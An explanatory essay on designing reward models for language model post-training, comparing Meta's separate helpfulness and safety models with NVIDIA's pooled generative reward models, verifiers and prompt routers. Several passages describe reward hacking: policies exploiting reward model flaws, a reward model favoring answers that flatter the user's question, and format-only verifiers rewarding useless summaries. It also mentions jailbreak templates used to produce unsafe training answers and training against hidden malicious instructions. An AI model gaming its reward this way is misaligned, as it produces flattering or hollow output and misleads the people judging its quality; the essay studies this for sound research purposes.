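If the better answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.313 without a margin and 0.693 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin keeps pushing the scores apart. In a separate test, the smaller of two margin settings raised accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test from 62.5% to 63.0%. The extra safety term raised accuracy on the safety test only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

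### The cross-test

Meta then ran both finished models on both of its own test sets and on several public ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the answer that people had preferred:

| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta safety | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Anthropic helpful | 72.0 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic harmless | 71.0 | 74.7 |
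| OpenAI summaries | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| Stanford human preferences | 80.0 | 65.2 |

Each model does better in its own domain. On Meta's tests, the safety model trails by 7.0 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trails by only 1.7 points on safety. The extra safety term, which added 0.8 points by itself, may account for nearly half of that 1.7-point gap. A developer could apply the same term to the safety pairs when training a pooled model.

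Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each weekly batch, or about 14,000 in all. If half of them concerned safety, a rough 95% interval for the difference would be ±1.1 points. The 1.7-point gap would then probably be real, but a gap of 0.9 points might be due to chance.

On the other hand, the averages include many pairs on which people themselves barely had a preference. The gaps are wider where the preference was strong:

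| Strength of preference | Safety test: safety model | Safety test: helpfulness model | Helpfulness test: helpfulness model | Helpfulness test: safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 53.8 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 52.2 |

On the clearest safety pairs, the helpfulness model is wrong 10.1% of the time and the safety model 5.7%. Touvron and colleagues argue that clear pairs matter most for improving the chat model, and by that standard the safety model's advantage is substantial.

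The safety test also measures more than the ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. In the rest, both answers are safe or both are unsafe, so the model has to judge which is better on other grounds. The safety model gets 94.3% of the mixed pairs right, 56.9% of the pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of those with two unsafe answers. Meta gives only overall accuracy for the helpfulness model, so we can't tell whether it misses unsafe answers or merely ranks similar answers differently.

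These results don't test pooling, because Meta reports no single model trained on all the data. The helpfulness model comes closest, since its training data included a sample of the safety comparisons. A fully pooled model would have trained on all of them and could have used the extra safety term, so it might have closed the gap on safety, though it might also have lost accuracy on helpfulness.

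Touvron and colleagues suggest that each model did best in its own domain because the conflict between the two goals may interfere with a reward model's training. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear without any conflict if each model had more data and a better-suited loss for its own domain. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third model trained on all the data.

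### How Llama 2 combined the two scores

The chat model needed one reward for each answer, so Meta combined the two models with a rule. Some prompts carried a tag marking them as likely to draw unsafe answers. During PPO, the reward for an answer was:

- the safety score, if the prompt had the tag or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

Applied to scores published by Touvron and colleagues, the rule gives these rewards:

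| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward with tag | Reward without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of how Ponzi schemes work | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refusal to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast, one version | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast, another version | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

With the tag, the refusal gets its safety score of 0.95 as the reward. Without the tag, the safety score is used only when it falls below the threshold, so that unsafe answers get a low reward. The refusal's safety score is far above the threshold, so its reward is instead its helpfulness score of 0.20.

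Near the threshold, a small difference in safety score can change the reward substantially. Both versions of the roast jokes consist of insults followed by a request not to take them seriously, and their safety scores differ by 0.13. On an untagged prompt, that difference moves the reward from 0.05 to 0.66.

Meta chose a cautious threshold of 0.15. On its safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the tags were the only protection against the other 45%.

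Before using the reward, Meta converted each score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which turns 0.05 into −2.94 and 0.66 into 0.66. It then shifted and rescaled them to a standard mean and spread, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. Rescaling all the scores together doesn't make the two models' scores comparable. Touvron and colleagues found that both models' average scores rose with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale, which makes each score more trustworthy within its own domain, but the two scales could still differ.

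Meta trained the first four reinforcement learning versions of the chat model with only rejection sampling, then added PPO on top. Human reviewers and GPT-4 rated the finished chat models well against their competitors. Meta didn't train any version with a single pooled reward model, so these ratings can't show whether using separate reward models helped.

A policy that learns to exploit its own reward models should score worse under one trained on different data. Touvron and colleagues therefore also scored Meta's chat model with a more general reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, and saw no divergence between its scores and those of the reward models used in training. A developer who trains with specialist reward models could use a pooled model for the same check.

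### One reward model for Llama 3

By 2024, Meta had stopped using separate reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model covering different capabilities. About 82% of its preference data was general English, and the rest covered code, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. Without reweighting, general English would therefore have dominated a scalar model's loss.

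Meta gave no accuracy figures for a version of Llama 3 with two reward models, so the change to one doesn't show that a single model was more accurate. Simplicity is a likely motive. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists managing complexity as one of three priorities and gives it as a reason for choosing a relatively simple training procedure over PPO and similar algorithms.

Llama 3's training procedure also relied less on the reward model. It combined fine-tuning on example answers, rejection sampling, and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. The reward model only picked the best of several answers to one prompt, and the policy had fewer chances to exploit its flaws than in Llama 2, where each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations. Developers who plan long online reinforcement learning should therefore be careful about treating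 Llama 3 as a precedent.

Meta also used specialist reward models for Llama 3. They filtered the math training data, some by judging the outcome of a solution and others by judging each step. Meta checked code by running it. It applied these checks before training the policy on the examples, and used the pooled reward model for general preferences.

### Verifiers for what can be checked

NVIDIA's recent models divide the work in a similar way, but during reinforcement learning itself. The company's pooled reward models go back at least to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in 2024, which rated each answer on several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA gave most domains a verifier or a task-specific judge:

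| Domain | Tasks | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 121,000 | A correct answer |
| Competition coding | 22,000 | Passing up to 50 unit tests |
| Science questions | 135,000 | Choosing the right option |
| Structured output | 9,000 | Matching a required JSON format exactly |
| Instruction following, simple constraints | 46,000 | Meeting constraints that a program can check |
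| Instruction following, long conversations | 3,000 | A language model's verdict that the answer follows the instructions |
| Long documents | 12,000 | A language model's assessment of the answer |
| Tool use | About 1,700 | Leaving a database in the correct final state |

This arrangement removes much of the reason for a separate math or code reward model, because training on problems with known answers doesn't require a reward model to predict which solution is right. The choice between pooled and specialist reward models then matters mainly for chat, safety, and tasks such as writing readable code, where tests don't determine which response is better.

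Verifiers are imperfect too. In the structured output tasks, NVIDIA asks the policy to summarize a document in a given format but rewards only the format, so a useless summary in correctly formatted JSON earns the full reward. The language models that judge long conversations and long documents can also make mistakes, as reward models can.

NVIDIA trained the policy on all these environments at once. It found that training on a single environment often damaged other abilities irreversibly, while training on the mixture steadily improved scores on every benchmark. Like the *Maco-RL* results, this is evidence for mixing tasks when training a policy. It provides little evidence about whether to mix preference data in a reward model, because each task kept its own source of reward.

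### How NVIDIA trains its reward model

For open-ended conversation, NVIDIA trained one generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a large reasoning model. The reward model reads the conversation and two candidate answers, and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

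It learns through GRPO, with human ratings as the target. The reward for one judgment is:

reward = −10F − |error in first rating| − |error in second rating| − |error in ranking|

Here F is 1 if the judgment breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose people rated the two answers 4 and 2 and gave a ranking of 2. A judgment with ratings of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3 earns −1 − 0 − 1 = −2. A judgment with ratings of 2 and 4 and a ranking of 5 reverses the preference and earns −2 − 2 − 3 = −7. A judgment that matches all three human numbers earns 0, or −10 if its format is wrong.

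Su and colleagues rewarded only a correct verdict in the right format, so a judgment that barely favored the better answer received the same reward as one that got the size of the difference right. The Nemotron reward distinguishes these cases, so a model trained with it should learn more about how good each answer is, though neither group compared the two methods.

The training data combine HelpSteer3, synthetic safety pairs, and a subset of votes from the public chatbot comparison site LMArena. NVIDIA shows the model each pair in both orders, so that favoring the first answer doesn't help it.

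The safety pairs address the problem that led Meta to train two models:

- For a harmful prompt, the better answer is safe and the worse one is unsafe. NVIDIA gets the unsafe answers by using jailbreak templates, or by prompting models directly and keeping the outputs that a safety classifier flags.
- For a harmless prompt, the better answer responds to the request and the worse one refuses. Templates that tell a model to refuse produce the unnecessary refusals.

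To do well on both kinds of pair, a reward model must identify dangerous prompts, because always favoring refusals would fail on the second kind and always favoring compliance would fail on the first. Touvron and colleagues thought this skill would be difficult to combine with judging helpfulness. Five open models wrote candidate answers, which should make it harder for the reward model to succeed by recognizing one model's style.

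NVIDIA's reward model improved steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test as training went on, but NVIDIA did not publish results for a separate safety model or for a version trained without the safety pairs. It chose a generative model over a scalar one, citing other researchers' findings that generative models generalize better and are harder to exploit.

NVIDIA's best evidence for pooling comes from the HelpSteer3 study, where the pooled model beat every specialist. NVIDIA reused that study's data and method. But the study had no safety specialist, so it didn't test a separate reward model for safety, the division that Meta considered most important.

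To train Nano, NVIDIA had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, compared each answer with two others, and averaged the two ratings it received. If the two answers in a comparison got the same rating, the ranking broke the tie. For example, two answers rated 4 with a ranking of 3 would get 4.5 and 3.5.

The reward model scored only the final answers, and the policy began to write longer and longer reasoning before them. So even with a single reward model, NVIDIA had to add a separate rule to control length. It gave a bonus to responses that were shorter than the others in their group, which cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

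### Written principles and a larger model

For Nemotron 3 Super in 2026, NVIDIA changed its reward model by training it to follow written principles, which it used to steer the policy on subjects such as safety and the policy's own identity. NVIDIA started from the same Qwen model and added newer human preference data. It used the reward model alongside the verifiers throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in a final stage devoted to preferences.

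According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), if the developer supplies several principles, the reward model rates and ranks both answers under each one, then gives an overall judgment. Only the overall scores reach the policy. If the developer supplies no principles, the reward model judges general helpfulness and quality.

Like the criteria in Skill-RM, the principles can change with the prompt while the reward model's weights stay the same. NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat ability in several rounds. After each round, it looked for weaknesses on internal benchmarks and collected data to address them. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, principles made this easier because NVIDIA could target a new weakness without retraining the reward model. The report's account of this benefit doesn't compare accuracy with and without principles. That comparison would be useful because Sun and colleagues saw safety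 accuracy on RewardBench 2 drop when they added learned criteria.

Developers can read Llama 2's rule to see exactly when the safety score overrides helpfulness. In Ultra's reward model, the network weighs the principles to reach an overall judgment, so a developer has to test whether a safety principle takes priority when it conflicts with another.

NVIDIA found that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Reward models that reason before judging reduced the problem, but many failures remained. NVIDIA therefore also made the next reward model larger, building it on Ultra itself, which has 550 billion parameters, and gave it more training data.

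*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives no figures for how often the exploitation occurred. But if the observation holds elsewhere, a developer who splits a fixed budget among several small specialists gives the policy weaker reward models to exploit, even if each is accurate on a benchmark.

A large reward model can be reused to train other policies. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA used Ultra's reward model to train a much smaller model that handles text and images on local hardware. NVIDIA had trained the reward model with a penalty on long reasoning to shorten its judgments.

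Meta's experience suggests some caution about reusing a reward model with a new policy. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on, and Meta collected new comparisons from its latest chat model before each round of training. A developer who reuses a reward model should at least test it on the new policy's answers.

### Specialist policies

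NVIDIA trains specialists for Ultra, but they are policies rather than reward models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes separate teacher models for software engineering, office work, search, terminal use, chat, science and math, and several other areas. NVIDIA distills all of them into the final model, with the same basic method that Su and colleagues used to merge three specialist reward models into one.

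The teachers learn in different ways, and several have their own source of reward. The software engineering teacher earns reward by passing hidden tests. The chat teacher learns from the pooled reward model. Another teacher learns to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a program checks whether it made the tool call that the attacker wanted. Safety training therefore uses both the reward model and a verifier, depending on whether a program can detect the failure.

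The training of two of the teachers suggests that a narrow domain benefits from outside data. NVIDIA added general preference training for the teacher of instruction following and factuality to keep it from overfitting to its own tasks. Meta similarly used 10% helpfulness data in the safety model. NVIDIA also gave the science and math teacher a final stage of reinforcement learning on subjects outside science, such as the humanities and sociology, and saw large improvements in every domain. Neither NVIDIA example concerns a reward model's accuracy, but both are evidence against dividing the data too strictly.

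Specialist teachers trained through very different procedures did not combine well, so NVIDIA had to fine-tune the student briefly on data from each such teacher's training before distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that without this step, the student's answers were too unlike the teacher's for the teacher's guidance to be reliable. The reward models that Su and colleagues merged had all started from the student's base model. A developer merging reward models built by different teams could run into the same problem as NVIDIA.

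Another NVIDIA model from 2026, Nemotron-Cascade 2, shows a limit of separate rewards. NVIDIA trained it on most domains one after another, in an order chosen to limit how much each stage undid earlier gains. Instruction following came first because training on it could lower the model's scores on human preference, while later preference training hardly affected instruction following. A program supplied the reward for instruction following, and a generative reward model supplied the reward for preference training. Separate reward models can prevent interference between domains in the reward models themselves, but interference can still occur in a single policy that learns from all of them.

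NVIDIA kept the same overall design in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines verifiable rewards, preference training and specialist teachers, including one for alignment. It sends each answer to the verifier or reward model that matches its task.

The results for Nemotron 3.5 Super show why it is hard to judge a reward design by the finished policy. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model scores 52.7, while the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 34.3. In style-adjusted human votes on Text Arena, the two score about the same, at 1,420 ± 12 and 1,426 ± 7 respectively. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 12 points lower than Ultra. The two models differ in base model, data and teachers, so none of these differences can be attributed to the reward model.

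## Sending each prompt to the right model

When a developer assembles training prompts from separate datasets, as NVIDIA did, every prompt comes with a label that determines which model it goes to. Prompts typed by users have no such label, so a router has to read each one and choose a model. The router will sometimes choose the wrong one, which can lower accuracy by more than the right specialist would have raised it.

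### Labels, classifiers and blends

The simplest way to route prompts is by dataset label, as Su and colleagues did. This takes no extra computation and makes no mistakes as long as all the prompts in each dataset belong to one domain.

A trained classifier can replace the label. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on at most 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, including school math, medical questions and yes/no questions about a passage. The classifier identified the right dataset for 99.7% of prompts. It sent them to specialized versions of a language model rather than to reward models, but the routing task is the same. Real user prompts would be harder to sort, because these datasets differ in format as well as subject.

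A classifier can also predict which reward model will judge a prompt best without first predicting the prompt's domain. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LASeR* with four general reward models of about 7 billion parameters. They labeled each RewardBench prompt with the reward model that ranked its two answers correctly by the widest margin, then trained a classifier on those labels. A policy trained with this router averaged 74.6 on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.9 for a policy trained with only the reward model that scored best on RewardBench. The labeling method may partly explain the lack of improvement, since a reward model with widely spread scores can have the widest margin without being the most reliable.

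Some routers blend several scores instead of picking one model. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model with 20 small scoring layers on top of one frozen network. A router reads the prompt and gives each layer a weight, and the reward is the weighted average of the 20 scores. On a large general preference dataset, removing a layer changed which response scored higher in only about 1% of the pairs where that layer contributed most, so the layers largely duplicated one another. Such a model is a pooled reward model with a router inside, because it trains on pooled data and shares nearly all its weights across domains.

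### How accurate the router must be

Suppose that on one domain's prompts the right specialist has accuracy s, the specialist that receives the misrouted prompts has accuracy w, and the pooled model has accuracy g. If a share q of the prompts reaches the right specialist, then:

accuracy with routing = q × s + (1 − q) × w

Routing beats the pooled model when this is greater than g. Provided that s is greater than w, that means:

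q > (g − w) / (s − w)

On RewardBench's safety pairs, the DeepSeek-based safety specialist from Su and colleagues scores 83.92, their math specialist 68.92 and their pooled model 82.16. The break-even point is:

(82.16 − 68.92) / (83.92 − 68.92) = 13.24 / 15.00 = 0.883

Routing beats the pooled model only if the router sends more than 88% of safety prompts to the safety specialist. Routing gains 1.0 point over the pooled model at 95% and loses 1.2 points at 80%. Even a perfect router would gain only 1.8 points.

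The same calculation gives quite different answers for other scores in the study:

| Test | Right specialist | Math-only model | Pooled model | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench safety | 83.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 | 88% |
| RewardBench code | 94.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 69% |
| Safety, average of four benchmarks | 76.4 | 56.3 | 75.2 | 94% |

Routing mistakes hurt performance much less on code prompts than on safety prompts, because the math specialist is only about three points worse than the code specialist on code. The share of prompts that must be routed correctly to match a pooled model also falls when specialists have a large lead. Pan's small safety specialist beat a pooled model of the same size by 10 points. With that lead, routing would beat the pooled model with 74% of prompts sent correctly, even if the wrong specialist did no better than chance.

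The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The misrouted prompts are typical of the domain.** In practice they are likely to be the ambiguous ones. A harmful request phrased as a math problem is easy to misroute, and a math model may well reward a full solution.
- **Every misrouted safety prompt goes to the math model.** If some go to the code model, w becomes an average of the two models' safety scores, weighted by how many prompts each receives.
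- **The scores are exact.** The safety specialist beat the pooled model by 13 pairs out of 740. If its true lead were half a point, the break-even point would be 96%, and if it were five points, 73%.

The share q must also be measured on the domain in question, because a router that is right on 95% of all prompts could be right on only 80% of safety prompts if those are rare. Where the pooled model is at least as accurate as the specialist, as on RewardBench 2's safety prompts in the same study, even perfect routing can't improve on the pooled model's accuracy.

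A developer who also has a pooled model can use it for prompts whose domain is unclear. The break-even point then applies only to prompts sent to specialists, because the others get the pooled model's score under either design. Sending only the clear cases to specialists should raise q for those prompts, but it limits the total gain.

### Learning which reward model to use

Developers often have several reward models and don't know which is best for which prompts. LASER, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, learns this while the policy trains. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

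LASER picks one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. The chosen model ranks the policy's answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the resulting pairs. LASER then scores the choice by the training loss, with a lower loss giving a higher score. To choose a model, it predicts each one's score from the policy's internal representation of the prompts and adds a bonus for models it has seldom tried on similar prompts.

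With LASER, the policy averaged 76.3 on the three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 75.1 using whichever of the four reward models turned out to be best. On real chatbot conversations, LASER used a Qwen model for about half of the math prompts and favored other models for creative writing. However, Nguyen and colleagues had grouped these conversations so that each batch contained one category of prompt, so they had in effect done part of the routing by label.

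BayesianRouter, which Wu and Lu published in October 2025, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and starts with some knowledge of what each model is good at. It works as follows:

1. Before policy training, run all four reward models on 50,402 labeled preference pairs and record which models get each pair right.
2. Have a small language model read the prompt with each of the two answers, and turn the result into one list of numbers, h, that describes the pair.
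3. Give each reward model its own list of weights. Multiplying the weights by h and adding up the results gives the model's ability score for that pair. Where one reward model was right and another wrong, train the weights so that the first gets the higher score. This is the Bradley-Terry method again, with reward models as the competitors.
4. When policy training begins, treat each reward model's weights as uncertain. The trained weights become the center of a bell curve of possible values.
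5. For each new pair of answers from the policy, draw one set of weights at random from each reward model's curve and compute the scores. The reward model with the highest score labels the pair.
6. Train the policy on the labeled pairs with DPO.
7. Compare the loss on each pair with the batch average. A lower loss counts as a higher payoff, and the payoff updates the curve of the reward model that labeled the pair.

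The random draw in step 5 is called Thompson sampling. Suppose reward model A has an expected score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has an expected score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. B wins the draw about 31% of the time, so it still gets tried. If its expected score stays at 0.5 while its standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, it wins only 8% of the time. Wu and Lu found that LASER's selection rule often settled on one reward model after a few batches, before it had tried the others enough.

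### What BayesianRouter gained

Wu and Lu compared policies trained with different ways of choosing the reward model. The first three benchmarks test chat and are scored by win rate against the starting policy, and the other two measure accuracy on school math and general knowledge. For each benchmark, the single reward model in the table is the one that turned out best. The offline router uses only steps 1 to 3 and doesn't learn during policy training.

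| Benchmark | Best single reward model | LASER | Offline router | BayesianRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| MT-Bench | 56.3 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 64.8 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter beats the best single reward model on all five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The largest lead, on MT-Bench, equals two of its 80 prompts, and the lead on GSM8K equals 15 of 1,319 problems. Any one of these differences could be luck, but their consistency is encouraging. LASER does worse than the best single model on all five benchmarks, which contradicts its developers' results with other reward models.

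The accuracy of the labels is a more direct test of the routing. On 1,723 test pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets that trained the router, the offline router's choices were right 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, which was new to it, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, a difference of eight pairs out of 2,939. The results by domain are less favorable:

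| RewardBench 2 domain | Best reward model in that domain | Best reward model overall | Offline router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 70.9 | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| Math | 90.1 | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| Safety | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Focus | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.1 |

The router is less accurate than the best model for the domain in four of the five domains. Based on the domain sizes implied by the published percentages, a fixed rule that sent each domain's prompts to its best model would label about 89.6% of all pairs correctly. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the router, because the rule uses the test scores to choose the best models. Still, a developer with reliable domain labels may not need a learned router.

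Both test sets leave out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%. Restoring those pairs would lower every accuracy and shrink the gaps between methods in proportion.

The four reward models are also small, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and none specializes in a domain. BayesianRouter's results therefore show that choosing among general models can help. Choosing correctly among specialists might help more, but a wrong choice would probably also do more harm.

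Learning during policy training added little accuracy when Wu and Lu tested it on pairs with known correct labels. They replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs as if the policy had written them. BayesianRouter labeled 88.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 87.9% for the offline router alone.

One weakness of this method is that it favors reward models whose labels give a low loss. A low loss means the policy learned the label easily, which can happen when the reward model shares the policy's mistakes. Some pairs also give a low loss whichever model labels them. Wu and Lu tried correcting for this by comparing the chosen model's loss with the average over all four models on the same pair. Without the offline training, this raised label accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%, but it requires running every reward model on every pair, which routing is supposed to avoid.

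The loss does seem to carry useful information, though. When Nguyen and colleagues based LASER's payoff on whether the preferred answers were correct, the policy's average on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 76.3 to 73.9.

### Scores on different scales

DPO requires only the ranking of two answers, so BayesianRouter can switch reward models from pair to pair without comparing scores from different models. Other training methods compare scores across prompts, so a difference in scale between reward models can seriously harm training.

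Suppose a math specialist scores four answers to a math prompt at 11, 12, 13 and 14, while a chat specialist scores four answers to a chat prompt at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A developer who keeps the four highest-scoring answers overall will keep every math answer, including the worst, and no chat answers.

The usual fix is to standardize the scores by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The scores in both groups then become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the developer keeps the best two answers to each prompt. A similar method works when several rewards apply to the same answer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardizes each reward separately before combining them, so that the one with the largest scale doesn't dominate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does the same with two bonus rewards before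 adding them to its main reward with a small weight.

Standardizing also discards information. If all four math answers are wrong, the least bad one still gets a score of 1.34, the same as an excellent chat answer. If the four answers are almost equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones.

Calibration is meant to keep this information. The developer collects answers with known human preferences and fits a curve that converts each model's scores into the probability that people would prefer the answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the right curve depends on the type of prompt, so the same score can mean different things for code and creative writing. Fitting a separate curve for each specialist would partly solve this problem. The curves also go out of date as the policy improves and its answers change,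 so the developer has to keep collecting preferences and refitting the curves.

### Prompts that belong to two domains

Some prompts have no single right specialist reward model. Suppose a user asks for a script that tries every password on a list against a website. The user may be testing their own site or attacking someone else's. A code specialist will probably give the highest score to the script that works best, while a safety specialist may give it to a refusal.

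In other cases the prompt looks harmless and the problem is in the answer. For example, a user might ask for a login page and get an answer that works but stores passwords unencrypted. A router that reads only the prompt has no basis for using the safety reward model. BayesianRouter also reads the answers and could in principle learn to detect such cases, but it still picks only one reward model.

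Su and colleagues acknowledge that sending a mixed prompt to one specialist can leave out relevant criteria. Molavi and colleagues found a similar effect in language models when they put a math problem and a yes/no question in the same prompt. A router that chose one specialized model for the whole prompt scored 61.6% on the math and 63.9% on the yes/no questions, while one that could switch models at every token scored 59.0% on the math and 73.0% on the yes/no questions. A scalar reward model can't switch partway through because it gives one score for the whole answer, but a generative one might use different specialists for different parts of its judgment.

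The alternative is to run both specialists and combine their scores. Llama 2's rule did this by letting a low safety score override helpfulness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smoother rule for scalar reward models:

1. For each reward model, choose a reference answer that is good enough. For safety, this can be a stock refusal.
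2. Subtract the reference answer's score from the new answer's score. This removes the arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts and between models.
3. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference into the probability that the new answer beats the reference.
4. Take the logarithm of each probability and add the results.

If the judgments on code and safety are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough on both. Here is the paper's numerical example, with code and safety as the two qualities:

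| Answer | Chance of beating the code reference | Chance of beating the safety reference | Sum of score differences | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Excellent code, doubtful safety | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

Adding the score differences directly produces a tie, because the excellent code makes up for the doubtful safety. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks the answer that is good on both higher, because raising a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds much less to the total than raising it from 0.45 to 0.90.

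In an experiment with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, this rule produced better policies than adding the raw scores, whether the penalty for drifting from the original policy was strong or weak. But it doesn't correct an overconfident reward model. If a code specialist's score differences are all twice as large as they should be, its probabilities will be too extreme.

Running two specialists on a prompt also takes two calls instead of one, and the developer still has to decide which prompts need both. A pooled model gives a mixed prompt one score, so the developer doesn't need a rule for combining scores. But it can learn how to weigh working code against safety only if its training pairs include prompts where the two conflict.

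## Whether the difference survives reinforcement learning

In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the specialists beat the pooled model by an average of 6.0 points on one base model and 2.4 on the other, but only in judging finished answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy adapts its answers to the scores it gets, so a lead on test pairs can shrink, disappear or reverse by the end of training.

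### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

As the policy trains, its answers resemble those in a benchmark less, so benchmark accuracy becomes a poorer guide to how well the reward model scores them. This is why Meta kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2.

Training also pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to any answer that opens by praising the user's question, and 1% of the policy's answers do so. This flaw would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, but best-of-16 sampling would select an answer with the praise on 15% of prompts, and best-of-200 would do so on 87%. Online reinforcement learning increases the effect further because each update makes the praise more common in the next batch. A reward model with more mistakes could do less damage if they didn't all favor the same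 habit.

The size of the score gaps matters as well as the ranking. Take a policy that gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training changes z to raise the expected reward, and the strength of the push is:

push on z = p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

If p is 0.5 and A scores two points higher than B, the push is 0.5. If A scores only 0.01 higher, the push is 0.0025 and the policy learns almost nothing from the comparison. Both cases count as equally correct on a benchmark. GRPO standardizes the scores within each group of answers, which removes differences in overall scale but not in relative spacing. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 become −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73, so training barely distinguishes the first three answers.

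Some reward model mistakes do no harm, such as misjudging answers that the policy would never write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that a few even help, and proposes versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake harms training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

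### The same reward models in best-of-n and in PPO

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, so benchmark accuracy should predict results better there than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tasks, including math, coding and factual questions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Scores in the math domain predicted results on math and coding tasks especially well, which suggests that a domain score can help a developer choose a reward model for best-of-n in that domain.

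The PPO runs started from the same Tulu model. This table shows 8 of the 17 reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tasks, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
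| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A very bad reward model ruins the policy, as the last row shows. Above a score of about 50, extra accuracy made no difference to PPO results as long as the reward model came from the same model lineage as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. If that held generally, the specialists' lead over a pooled model would be far too small to matter.

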